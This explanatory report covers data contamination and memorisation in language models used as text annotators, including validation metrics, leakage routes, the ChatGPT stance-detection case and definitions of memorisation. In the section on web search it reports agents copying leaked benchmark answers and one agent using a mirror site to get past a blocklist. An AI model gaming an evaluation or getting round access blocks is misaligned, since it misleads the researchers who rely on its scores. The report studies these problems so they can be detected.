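# Data contamination and memorisation in closed language models used as text annotators

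## How a language model is validated as an annotator, and why hidden training data matters

Text annotation means sorting texts into categories, or placing them on a scale, according to written rules. Social scientists use it to turn speeches, news stories, survey answers and social media posts into numbers. Trained readers, and later paid crowd workers, used to do this work. Since about 2023, researchers have given more and more of it to large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and follow instructions written in ordinary language.

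Researchers validate a language model as an annotator by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of texts. Close agreement may mean that the model can apply the labelling rules to texts that were not in its training data. But if the sample and its human labels were in that data, some of the agreement may come from memorisation. Contamination is the presence of such evaluation material in a model's training data or in sources it can look up. Memorisation is the change in a model's behaviour on an item caused by training on that item. Many of the most widely used models are closed, meaning that their developers publish neither the model nor its training data, so outside researchers cannot search the data for the sample.

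### Sorting party programmes by topic

Much social science data starts as text, which expert readers interpret and turn into quantitative variables (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*). The Manifesto Project, which began in 1979 and covers elections back to 1945, is a large example. *The Manifesto Corpus* (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski, 2016) describes its method. The project hires and trains country experts, usually political scientists who are native speakers. Each expert cuts a party's election programme into "quasi-sentences", which contain exactly one statement each, and gives each one of 56 codes for policy topics and goals. Researchers then count the codes, most often to place parties on a left–right scale. By 2016 the corpus held about 620,000 digitally coded quasi-sentences.

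The codebook is the set of written rules that define the categories and explain how to apply them, ideally with examples and instructions for unclear cases. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), code 101, "Foreign Special Relationships: Positive", covers favourable mentions of countries with which the party's own country has a special tie, such as Britain's former colonies or, for Germany, East Germany. The title alone doesn't make this clear. Some categories are also hard to tell apart. A pledge to raise benefits for poor families could plausibly go under 503 (equality) or 504 (welfare state expansion), and the coder has to pick one.

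Gold labels are the human labels that researchers treat as the standard when they score a model. These labels contain mistakes too. Nearly every manifesto is coded only once, by a single coder, as Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) note in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) re-examined the labels from that study's coding experiment and found that trained coders matched the master code on 47% of the units in a British excerpt and 60% in one from New Zealand.

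To label text with a language model, a researcher puts a sentence and the codebook, or a short version of it, into the prompt and asks for a code. The target corpus is everything the researcher wants labelled, perhaps a million sentences, most without gold labels. The validation sample is the much smaller set that has gold labels. The researcher infers how well the model labels the corpus from how well it labels this sample. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, advises at least 20 to 30 texts per category in the sample and rules out using it to improve the prompt.

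### Measuring agreement

Suppose the task is only to say whether a sentence is about environmental protection, and the validation sample has 1,000 sentences. The counts here are invented.

| | Gold label: environment | Gold label: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: environment** | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| **Model: other** | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the model's label matches the gold label, (60 + 870) / 1,000 = 0.93. Precision is the share of the model's "environment" labels that are right, 60/90 = 0.67. Sensitivity is the share of true environment sentences that the model labels "environment", 60/100 = 0.60. (Machine-learning papers usually call this measure recall, but this report uses that word for producing a label from memory.) F1, here 0.63, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either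 is low.

The 0.93 flatters the model. A program that answered "other" every time would reach 0.90 and find nothing. Chance-corrected measures deal with this. Cohen's kappa starts from the agreement that two annotators would reach by assigning labels at random, each at their own overall rate. The gold labels mark 10% of sentences as environmental and the model marks 9%, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.828. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the model covers:

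κ = (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.59

The program that always answers "other" gets a kappa of zero. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels. For this table, alpha is also 0.59.

The gap between raw and corrected agreement is large in practice. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students label 100 texts for each of 14 published political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The students agreed on more than 85% of the texts in these four, but alpha was below 0.45. Averages can also hide which category the errors are in, so *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking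 error category by category on a gold sample.

With all 56 manifesto codes the task is much harder. Li and Fang tested eight models through their developers' paid services. Four cheaper models gave the exact code for 21% to 34% of 150,000 quasi-sentences, and four stronger ones for 31% to 48% of a 30,000-sentence subset. Guessing evenly among the codes would score about 2%. The best result is near the lower of the two figures for trained human coders, though the humans coded different texts. Li and Fang acknowledge that the manifestos and the codebook may have been in the pretraining data. Even if they were, the models got far too many codes wrong to have been reproducing a memorised copy of the database, but they may still have recalled some of the correct answers.

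### What agreement is evidence for

An annotation procedure is valid if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Agreement with gold labels is one kind of evidence for that. Measurement theorists call it convergent validity, meaning that the new instrument gives about the same results as an accepted measurement of the same concept. This evidence is only as good as the accepted measurement. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models on their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed with one another most, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. The researchers conclude that a mismatch between model and human is not necessarily the model's error, because people also disagreed about many of the same texts. If a model matched one coder's labels far more often than a second trained coder could, that would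 be some reason to suspect that those labels were in its training data.

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined how published studies validate their models. They screened 2,143 papers published from 2022 to September 2025 in five journals in political science, psychology and general behavioural science. Separate searches of three sociology journals found no qualifying papers. The final sample was 27 papers in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in total. The model annotated or coded data in 47 of these tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

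The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, in six papers. For most of the other 42 tasks, they relied on convergent validity (39 tasks in 22 papers according to the review's text, 38 tasks according to its figure caption). They used human data as the standard in 30 tasks (16 papers) and another computational method, such as a word-count dictionary, in 16 tasks (12 papers), sometimes alongside human labels. In 28 of the 42 validated tasks, they examined only one aspect of validity.

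The comparisons were often weak. Desai and colleagues found that researchers mostly reported percent agreement or correlations, which do not correct for chance, and one gold sample contained only 50 of 68,000 posts. The review covers just 27 papers from prestigious journals, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, other researchers are likely to copy these studies, which validated models mainly by comparing their output with existing labels. OpenAI's models, most of them closed, were the most common choice.

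The review places contamination under discriminant validity instead, which concerns whether an instrument is picking up something other than the target concept, such as memory of the answer. As an example of a check, it cites Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025). In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, they had GPT-3.5 place European parties from left to right, then searched for their benchmark data in ten years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on.

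### How developers train a model, and who can see the data

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's billions of numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) likens the result to a very large logistic regression in which every token in the vocabulary is a possible outcome. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then annotates by completing a text. When the text is a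 codebook followed by a sentence to annotate, the most likely continuation is a code. Evaluation material can reach the model during pretraining or fine-tuning, and also after release, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) stresses.

How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are available only through the developer's service, and their weights and training data are private. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and run it on their own machines, but its training data may also be private. An open-data model comes with training data that people can search. Researchers use such labels loosely. Di Leo and colleagues call Alibaba's Qwen "open-source" although Alibaba has not released its training data, and Törnberg warns that downloadable models differ greatly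 in how open they are. Researchers can examine training data directly only if it is published. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), they drew 500,000 documents from the training corpus Dolma 3 to see what political material it held.

Li and Fang tested eight commercial models and ManifestoBERTa, a smaller model that the Manifesto Project had fine-tuned on its own labelled corpus. Because the project keeps that corpus available, they could drop every manifesto in it from ManifestoBERTa's test. They then removed another 2,443 quasi-sentences whose wording exactly matched something in the corpus, and scored the model on the remaining 51,716. It got 52% right. They could not screen the test this way for the commercial models, because they had no list of what those models were trained on.

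Fang and colleagues tell researchers to keep gold-labelled texts out of the prompt's examples, the fine-tuning data and the training data, because leakage inflates agreement with the gold labels. A researcher who uses a closed model can control the prompt and any fine-tuning they do themselves, but the developer chose the rest of the training data before the study began.

### The argument from hidden training data

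Törnberg uses the Manifesto Project to illustrate the worry. A language model has probably met that public database already and may be reproducing its labels, so a good score on it may not carry over to texts whose labels are not public. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The validation texts and their gold labels may have been in the model's training data.
2. If they were, the model agrees with the gold labels on those texts more often than it otherwise would.
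3. The target corpus was not in the training data in the same way.
4. So agreement on the validation sample overstates the agreement that the model would reach on the target corpus.

The items in a public dataset could plausibly have been in a model's training data. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this can happen because the dataset's makers took the texts from the web or because somebody later uploaded the finished dataset. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) showed ChatGPT printing the opening lines of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, complete with labels. The case is less clear for the Manifesto Project's corpus. Researchers do reuse its labels to test language models, as in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). But according to the project's software guide, users need an account to access the corpus, and its terms forbid redistribution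 without written permission, which should limit the number of stray copies. The programmes themselves are on party websites, but without the labels.

Exposure can raise agreement because a language model learns to predict the next token. If its training data contain a sentence followed by its code, the model can learn to produce that code after the sentence without applying any rule. Törnberg thinks that people tend to overstate this risk, because a next-word predictor may well not retain the columns of a data file, but still places the burden of evidence on whoever validates the model.

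Törnberg disputes the premise that gets the least attention, which is that the target corpus was not in the training data. If the target texts were in the training data too, exposure of the validation texts does no harm, because the validation sample still resembles the target corpus. This reply works better for texts than for labels. Researchers rarely pay to annotate a corpus whose labels are already public, so the target labels, at least, will usually be missing from the training data.

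The invented table illustrates how large the error could be. Suppose the model can identify 60 of every 100 environment sentences, and in the validation sample it also labels 20 of the other 40 correctly because it has memorised their labels. Sensitivity in that sample rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and kappa from 0.59 to 0.73, while accuracy rises only from 0.93 to 0.95. On a target corpus with the same mix of sentences but no memorised labels, the model still misses 40 of every 100 environment sentences. This argument rests on what may have been in the training data, so it supports only the conclusion that a given score may be too high. Establishing that the score is too high requires evidence that the model was exposed to the validation data in training and that this exposure changed the labels it assigned.

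## What can leak into a model, and by which routes

A model's training data can contain the texts of a validation sample, their gold labels or the codebook, each without the others. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* therefore distinguishes contamination by text, by label (which it calls "annotation") and by guidelines (here, the codebook). Researchers also use "task contamination" to mean training on other examples of the same task.

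### What each kind gives an annotator

In text contamination, the training data contain the texts but not their labels. For example, a Manifesto Project coder might file a pledge to raise benefits for poor families under 504 (welfare state expansion). A model trained on the party's programme may have learned the pledge's wording and which party wrote it, but it hasn't seen the code. The gain in accuracy is probably small, unless the text contains part of the answer. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* gives the example of MultiCoNER 2, a dataset for finding names in text, which was built using Wikipedia links. A model trained on Wikipedia pages with their markup has already seen many of the name boundaries it will have to find. A film review posted with its star rating would be a similar case for sentiment coding.

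In label contamination, the text and its code appear together in the training data, so the model can learn the answer. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, some researchers also count reworded and translated versions as contamination, which a search for matching strings would miss.

The damage also depends on which labels leaked. Benchmark makers usually split a dataset into training and test parts. If the test labels leaked, *NLP Evaluation in trouble* considers the experiment completely invalid. If only the training labels leaked, comparing the model with others trained on the same part is still fair, but nobody can claim that it did the task "zero-shot", without having learned from labelled examples. OpenAI, for instance, included part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, in GPT-4's training data.

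That second situation is task contamination, though there is some disagreement about the name. The survey cites a taxonomy that does not count "prior task understanding" as contamination at all. How much it matters depends largely on the claim being tested. Training on other coded manifestos undermines the claim that a model can follow an unfamiliar codebook from the prompt alone. It matters much less to someone who only wants the target corpus labelled well, since a skill learned on other sentences should help there too.

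Codebook contamination is the easiest kind to overlook, because codebooks are often public even when the data are not. For example, the ACE05 dataset requires a licence, but its guidelines are on the web. A model that has learned the full codebook may fill in rules that a researcher left out of a shortened prompt, such as which countries count under code 101. This helps with every text in the target corpus, as long as the researcher keeps using the same model and codebook.

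It can also do harm because, as Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs*, projects define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests. CAMEO, an older scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that has absorbed one definition may keep applying it when the prompt contains the other.

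### Pretraining data and fine-tuning collections

The most familiar route into a model is through web pages and code repositories that the developer's crawler copies. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* reports that C4, a web corpus used to train several models, contained the test sets of several benchmarks, which the crawler had picked up from GitHub.

Developers try to filter out such material, with mixed success. OpenAI acknowledged that a bug in its filtering script had let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, includes a "canary", a distinctive string that developers can search for to find and remove its files. OpenAI still found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data, and so dropped the benchmark from its evaluation. A canary helps only if people who copy the data also copy the string, and if the developer searches for it.

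Fine-tuning is a more direct route for labels. Collections such as FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions convert existing datasets into instructions paired with correct answers, which is almost exactly the form of an annotation prompt. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* considers contamination at this stage much less frequent, because researchers have to document their training data to publish. That reasoning doesn't apply to closed models, or even to all downloadable ones. Halterman and Keith found little about the fine-tuning of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, beyond its developer's statement that it had used instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Thousands of datasets would fit that description.

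Developers also fine-tune models on text that other models have written. If the model that wrote the text had learned a benchmark's answers, it may pass some of them on. Even without a leak, some "human" gold labels may come from a model, because crowd workers have started using language models for work they were supposed to do by hand. A similar model would then agree with those labels because the two models are alike, not because it annotates accurately.

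### Researchers' own queries and the stance-detection case

Researchers can also contaminate a model by testing it. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, describe how this could have happened with early versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI used prompts users had submitted for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and had people write or rank the answers. Those prompts could have included test items that researchers had typed in.

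One case concerns stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against some target. On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, Zhang, Ding and Jing posted a preprint in which they tested it on two sets of labelled tweets. One was SemEval 2016 Task 6, with targets such as Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. The other was P-Stance, on Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. OpenAI then updated ChatGPT several times. If OpenAI had trained it on those queries, later versions might do better on the same tweets.

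Aiyappa and colleagues first tested the 30 January 2023 version on 860 SemEval tweets. They later decided to add the 2,157 test tweets of P-Stance, but OpenAI had already withdrawn that version, so they tested the 13 February version on both datasets. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against", in percent. "V1" is the version used in the preprint, probably that of 30 November or 15 December.

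| ChatGPT version | SemEval: Clinton | SemEval: feminist movement | SemEval: abortion | P-Stance: Trump | P-Stance: Biden | P-Stance: Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, late 2022 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 79.4 |
| 30 January 2023 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 68.3 | – | – | – |
| 13 February 2023 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 79.6 |

On SemEval, the January version scored almost 9 points higher than V1 on average, but the February version's lead was down to 2 points. On P-Stance, the February version scored only 0.3 points higher than V1.

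Leakage could explain the January jump, but so could an improved model, and the measurements are unreliable. The V1 figures come from the preprint, which gave two F1 scores whose definitions seemed identical to Aiyappa and colleagues, so they had to guess which was the macro average. In January they entered tweets by hand, at about 40 an hour, and put many into a single chat, where earlier tweets could influence later answers. In February they used an unofficial API that opened a new chat for each tweet. They ran each tweet only once, so they could not estimate random variation.

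The P-Stance result is only weak evidence against leakage. Zhang, Ding and Jing had exposed both datasets, and only the SemEval score rose much. But the February version is the only later one tested on both, and by then most of the SemEval gain had gone too. V1 is not a clean baseline either. The SemEval data date from 2016, and Aiyappa and colleagues suspect that V1 may already have been contaminated.

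It is also unclear what the queries could have leaked. The prompts contained the tweet, the target and the permitted answers, but not the gold label. If the people ranking ChatGPT's answers preferred the correct stance, however, they would in effect have supplied a label, which Aiyappa and colleagues describe as possibly a weaker variant of label contamination. Only OpenAI could examine the training data to check whether this happened, so Aiyappa and colleagues conclude that their result neither proves nor disproves leakage.

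Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how common such exposure was. They searched for papers from ChatGPT's release to early October 2023 and found 212 that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of these, researchers had used the web interface, whose terms let OpenAI train on what users typed. These researchers submitted about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including over 95% of the material in question for more than half of the datasets. They submitted nearly all of the SemEval 2016 Task 6 test set. Some researchers had included gold labels, either as worked examples in the prompt or because they were asking ChatGPT to grade answers.

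These figures count the data OpenAI was free to train on, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it was used. Where a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed its authors had submitted the whole dataset, which may overstate the total. But they could not count unpublished experiments or the trial and error of writing prompts.

Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI could train on data sent through its programming interface (API) as well as on ChatGPT conversations. The later policy that Balloccu and colleagues quote excluded API data but still allowed training on ChatGPT conversations, and by January 2024 users could opt out. Other providers set their own terms, and any provider can change them, so the survey advises reading the latest policy before sending anything. For a validation study, the relevant terms are those that applied to the provider and account type on the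 day of each query, and they are worth saving. Even a provider that does not train on queries may store them for a time.

### Answers found by searching the web

A model with a search tool can find gold labels while it is annotating, even if they were never in its training data, so a knowledge cutoff does not prevent this kind of leak. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, logged the sources that three search agents from Perplexity retrieved while answering benchmark questions. The agents found copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written problems, and for about 1% of those in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. In one log, an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer in the copy. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions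 fell by roughly 15%. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page at the time, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

People copy medical exam questions to revision sites and forums, so blocking one site leaves copies on many others. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both question and answer. The agent they studied most closely, Tongyi Deep Research, opened pages with both question and answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, but for fewer than 1% in MedXpertQA, a newer one. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another older benchmark.

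An agent that finds a leaked answer might have answered correctly without it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a team of agents reached 11 answers on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, by unintended means. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that five other models tried to reach benchmark material in between 2.1% and 11.2% of runs. Blocking that material lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 points, depending on the model. They also found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without search. Some of those answers may come from memorised benchmark material and some from broad knowledge, but the two cannot be told apart from the score alone.

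All of these are question-answering tests. The closest case to annotation is in *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents millions of unlabelled items and asked for a label or value for each, with a budget far too small to run a large model on every item. The agents could search the web and build their own tools, but the researchers blocked pages that held the gold labels and models trained on them. In one of 60 runs, an agent got past the block while working on a task to tell human from machine-written documents. Hugging Face was unavailable, so the agent used a mirror site to download a detector whose makers had trained it partly on the test dataset. The gold labels reached the annotations through that detector's weights, although the agent never opened the labelled file. One case in 60 is reassuring, but there might well have been more without the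 blocklist.

This is the only route that a researcher can close completely, by using a model without search or other web access. If the study needs an agent, the researcher can check its logs afterwards. In a simple check described in *Agent2World* (2025), the researchers looked for any run of ten tokens that appeared in both the retrieved pages and the correct answer, and found none in 50 cases. Their correct answers were whole computer programs, but an annotation code is far too short for this method, so researchers would have to search the pages for the text being coded and then see whether a label appears beside it.

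### Three political datasets and the limits of a registration wall

Real datasets rarely fit just one kind of contamination. Halterman and Keith assessed three datasets before testing four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and judged all three unlikely to appear in full in the training data.

The BFRS dataset, on political violence in Pakistan, seems the least likely to have leaked into the models. Halterman and Keith report that it was not available online and that its creators sent it to them directly. The models' training data may include newspaper reports of the same events, but probably not the labels.

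The Crowd Counting Consortium's public data contains labels but not the texts they describe. Each entry gives the type of event and links to the news reports behind it, so Halterman and Keith had to collect the articles themselves. A web corpus could easily contain both the entry and the article, on separate pages. It is hard to say whether a model would connect the two in training, and Halterman and Keith did not test this. Keeping the labels and texts separate offers little protection when the model is an agent with web access, because the agent can follow the links in the data file.

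In the Manifesto Project's corpus, by contrast, the texts are public but the labels are behind registration. Halterman and Keith think the models' training data probably included the party programmes and the codebook. They rate this corpus the most exposed of the three, but note that the models also did worst on it. Mistral 7B's F1, weighted by category frequency, was 0.15, against 0.53 on BFRS and 0.65 on the protest data. But their version of the manifesto task has 142 categories, compared with 12 and 8 for the others, so a low score was likely in any case and, as with Li and Fang's results, does not rule out some recall.

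A registration wall stops ordinary crawlers, which don't create accounts or log in, but it cannot control what people do with the data once they have it. Han and colleagues note that anyone with access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face can re-upload it publicly, and the copies of Humanity's Last Exam that their agents found were unrestricted uploads by third parties. A registered user can also paste labelled sentences into a chat window. Balloccu and colleagues found unreleased datasets among the material sent to ChatGPT, which potentially made OpenAI the only organisation besides the authors to hold them. A password known only to the research team reduces the risk of re-uploading, but the team's own queries can still expose the data.

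A dataset can also lose its protection when it is published. Halterman and Keith announce the release of all three hand-coded datasets with their source texts, so their assessment holds for the models they tested but may not hold for models trained since.

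## Memorisation, recall and reasoning: what is being distinguished

A gold label can be in a model's training data without affecting how the model labels the text, because the model may not have retained the label or may not use it when answering. General knowledge from training, such as what each party usually says about immigration, can also change the model's label, even if no gold label was in the training data. The word "memorisation" is used for several of these things.

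### Definitions of memorisation

Research on privacy and copyright mostly defines memorisation as copying. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string "extractable" if the model produces it exactly when prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data, picking the most probable token at each step. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

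The length of the string matters because a capable model can guess short ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open-data model, on passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced ten-token endings about a quarter as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. A manifesto code is only three digits long, so a model that produces "504" after a pledge to raise benefits may have memorised that row of the dataset or may have worked out the right code.

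A string can also be probable just because it is common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. They compared the probability of an ending after its own opening with its average probability after other openings from the training data. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier work would have counted as memorised failed this test. The comparison doesn't work for labels, because code 504 should be much more probable after a welfare pledge than after other sentences, whether the model has memorised the label or is applying the codebook.

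Counterfactual memorisation suits annotation better. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the difference in performance on an item between models trained with the item and models trained without it:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here x is the item, S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that the training procedure A produces from that subset, and M measures how well the model does on x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues applied this to predicting the next token of a document, adapting a definition that Feldman proposed in 2020 for memorised labels in classification. For annotation, x is a text with its gold label, and M is 1 if the model assigns that label and 0 otherwise, so both averages are rates of agreement with the gold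 label. In the invented example from the first section, the model identified 60 of 100 environment sentences without memorised labels and 80 with them, so counterfactual memorisation averaged 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 over those sentences.

Under this definition, an answer that the model would have got right anyway does not count as memorised. The result depends on what counts as the item. Zhang and colleagues found that documents with many near-duplicates generally had low scores, because deleting one copy leaves the others in the training data. If ten copies of a labelled dataset were on GitHub, each would look harmless when tested alone. A validation study therefore has to compare the model with one that saw no copy of the labels. If the target texts were in the training data without labels, the comparison model should also have seen the validation texts without labels.

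Nobody outside the developer can calculate counterfactual memorisation for a closed model, because it requires many training runs and control over the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, using models with only about 112 million parameters. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times to score 50 passages. The metric Tiwari and colleagues propose avoids the retraining, but it needs the model's token probabilities. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* that most closed models return only text. Researchers using a closed model can therefore get only indirect evidence of the counterfactual memorisation they would like to measure.

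### Exposure, memorisation and use

Exposure often leaves no detectable memory. Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, an open-data model from 2021, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. This is a lower bound, but it is far from the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues found low counterfactual scores for both the easiest and the hardest documents. Models predicted the easiest ones well without having trained on them, and failed to learn the hardest ones even when they had. The same probably applies to labels. If a sentence is plainly about pollution, a good model will code it correctly whether or not it has seen the label.

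A model can also memorise a label without using it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled sentences from a sentiment dataset, including a random half of the test items. They then compared the seen and unseen halves. "Memorisation" was the difference in how often the pretrained model could fill in a hidden label, and "exploitation" was the difference in accuracy after they fine-tuned the model for the task. In one setting, memorisation was 15% and exploitation was under 1%.

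Magar and Schwartz also found the opposite pattern. When the labelled items came early in pretraining, exploitation reached 17% and was higher than memorisation. The model's score benefited from labels that it often could not fill in when tested directly. These were small models, fine-tuned for the task after pretraining, so the figures can't be applied to a current model that works from a prompt. But the results show that the two measures can differ, and a model that fails to reproduce a dataset's labels on request may still have benefited from them.

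Whether a model recalls what it has memorised also depends on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from a six-billion-parameter model when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the original text, and 65% when they used 450 tokens. They had chosen many of the sequences because the training data repeated them. An annotation prompt usually consists of the codebook followed by a sentence, and it may look nothing like the data file where the label appeared in training. Some memorisation is too weak to matter in practice. For certain books, Cooper and colleagues could attribute a passage to memorisation by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model had only a 10⁻²⁷ probability of generating it, which is too low for any feasible number of queries to produce the passage.

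Reproducing a text also does not prove that a model was trained on that exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models, found passages they could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had near-duplicates in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Deleting the official copy of a labelled dataset from an annotator model's training data may likewise leave many slightly altered copies, so "not in the training data" may mean only that the official copy is absent.

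### Knowledge of the codebook, the speaker and the outcome

Besides recalling a label or working it out from the text, a model can draw on facts and styles it learned without memorising any of the documents that contain them. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), language models very often learn this way. Whether such knowledge threatens a validity claim depends on whether it would help equally with the target corpus and whether the codebook permits an annotator to use it.

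Knowing the codebook meets both criteria, as does having learned the category from thousands of other labelled texts. Both are ordinary competence, unless the researcher claims that the prompt alone was enough. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) trained conventional classifiers on about a million tweets by members of the US Congress, to compare them with language models that place tweets on a left–right scale. People have trained text classifiers on examples for decades. If a validation text and its label were not among the examples, the model cannot be recalling that label, however many similar examples it has seen.

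A model that recognises the speaker is a harder case. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) code 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. The models coded every statement without a party name and with each of four party names inserted, with the wording otherwise identical. The Green Party's name made a "positive" code more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made it less likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, these two names had shifted human coders' answers in the same directions. Under the same statistical model, the Green name raised the probability of a "positive" code by 22 percentage points for the humans and by 46 for the language models. The estimate for the language models depends on the method, and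 the most cautious version is 14 points. The names of the two centre parties also affected the language models' codes, but had not affected those of the human coders.

A model may not need a party's texts to estimate its position. Di Leo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rank European parties given only their names and countries. The results correlated at 0.78 with expert placements for 2009, but agreed less with scores based on manifestos. They conclude that the model captures a party's reputation more than its policies. A researcher who gave the same model party programmes and validated the results against expert surveys could therefore get respectable agreement even if the model made no use of the programmes.

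Newer models still respond to names. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, simulate 791 different people reacting to posts by Spanish party leaders. Naming any of the three leaders as the author lowered support for the same post, by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1 for both Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 for Santiago Abascal. The model was simulating an audience, not annotating text, so the size of the effect may not transfer. The comparison with opinion polls is more useful here because it shows how a label based on reputation can go out of date. The model's left, centre and right personas ranked the leaders as real voters did in every poll up to its knowledge cutoff of June 2024, but the match weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025.

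Some codes require knowledge of the speaker. Under code 101, a coder can't tell whether a friendly mention of a country counts without knowing which country the party comes from. But if the task is to code what a sentence says about immigration, inferring the answer from the party's name is an error, even if no label ever leaked. Agreement with human coders can hide this error, because they tend to make it too. It is also likely to distort later analysis, since researchers often want to measure differences between parties. Validation on new texts by the same parties might not expose it, because the same shortcut works there.

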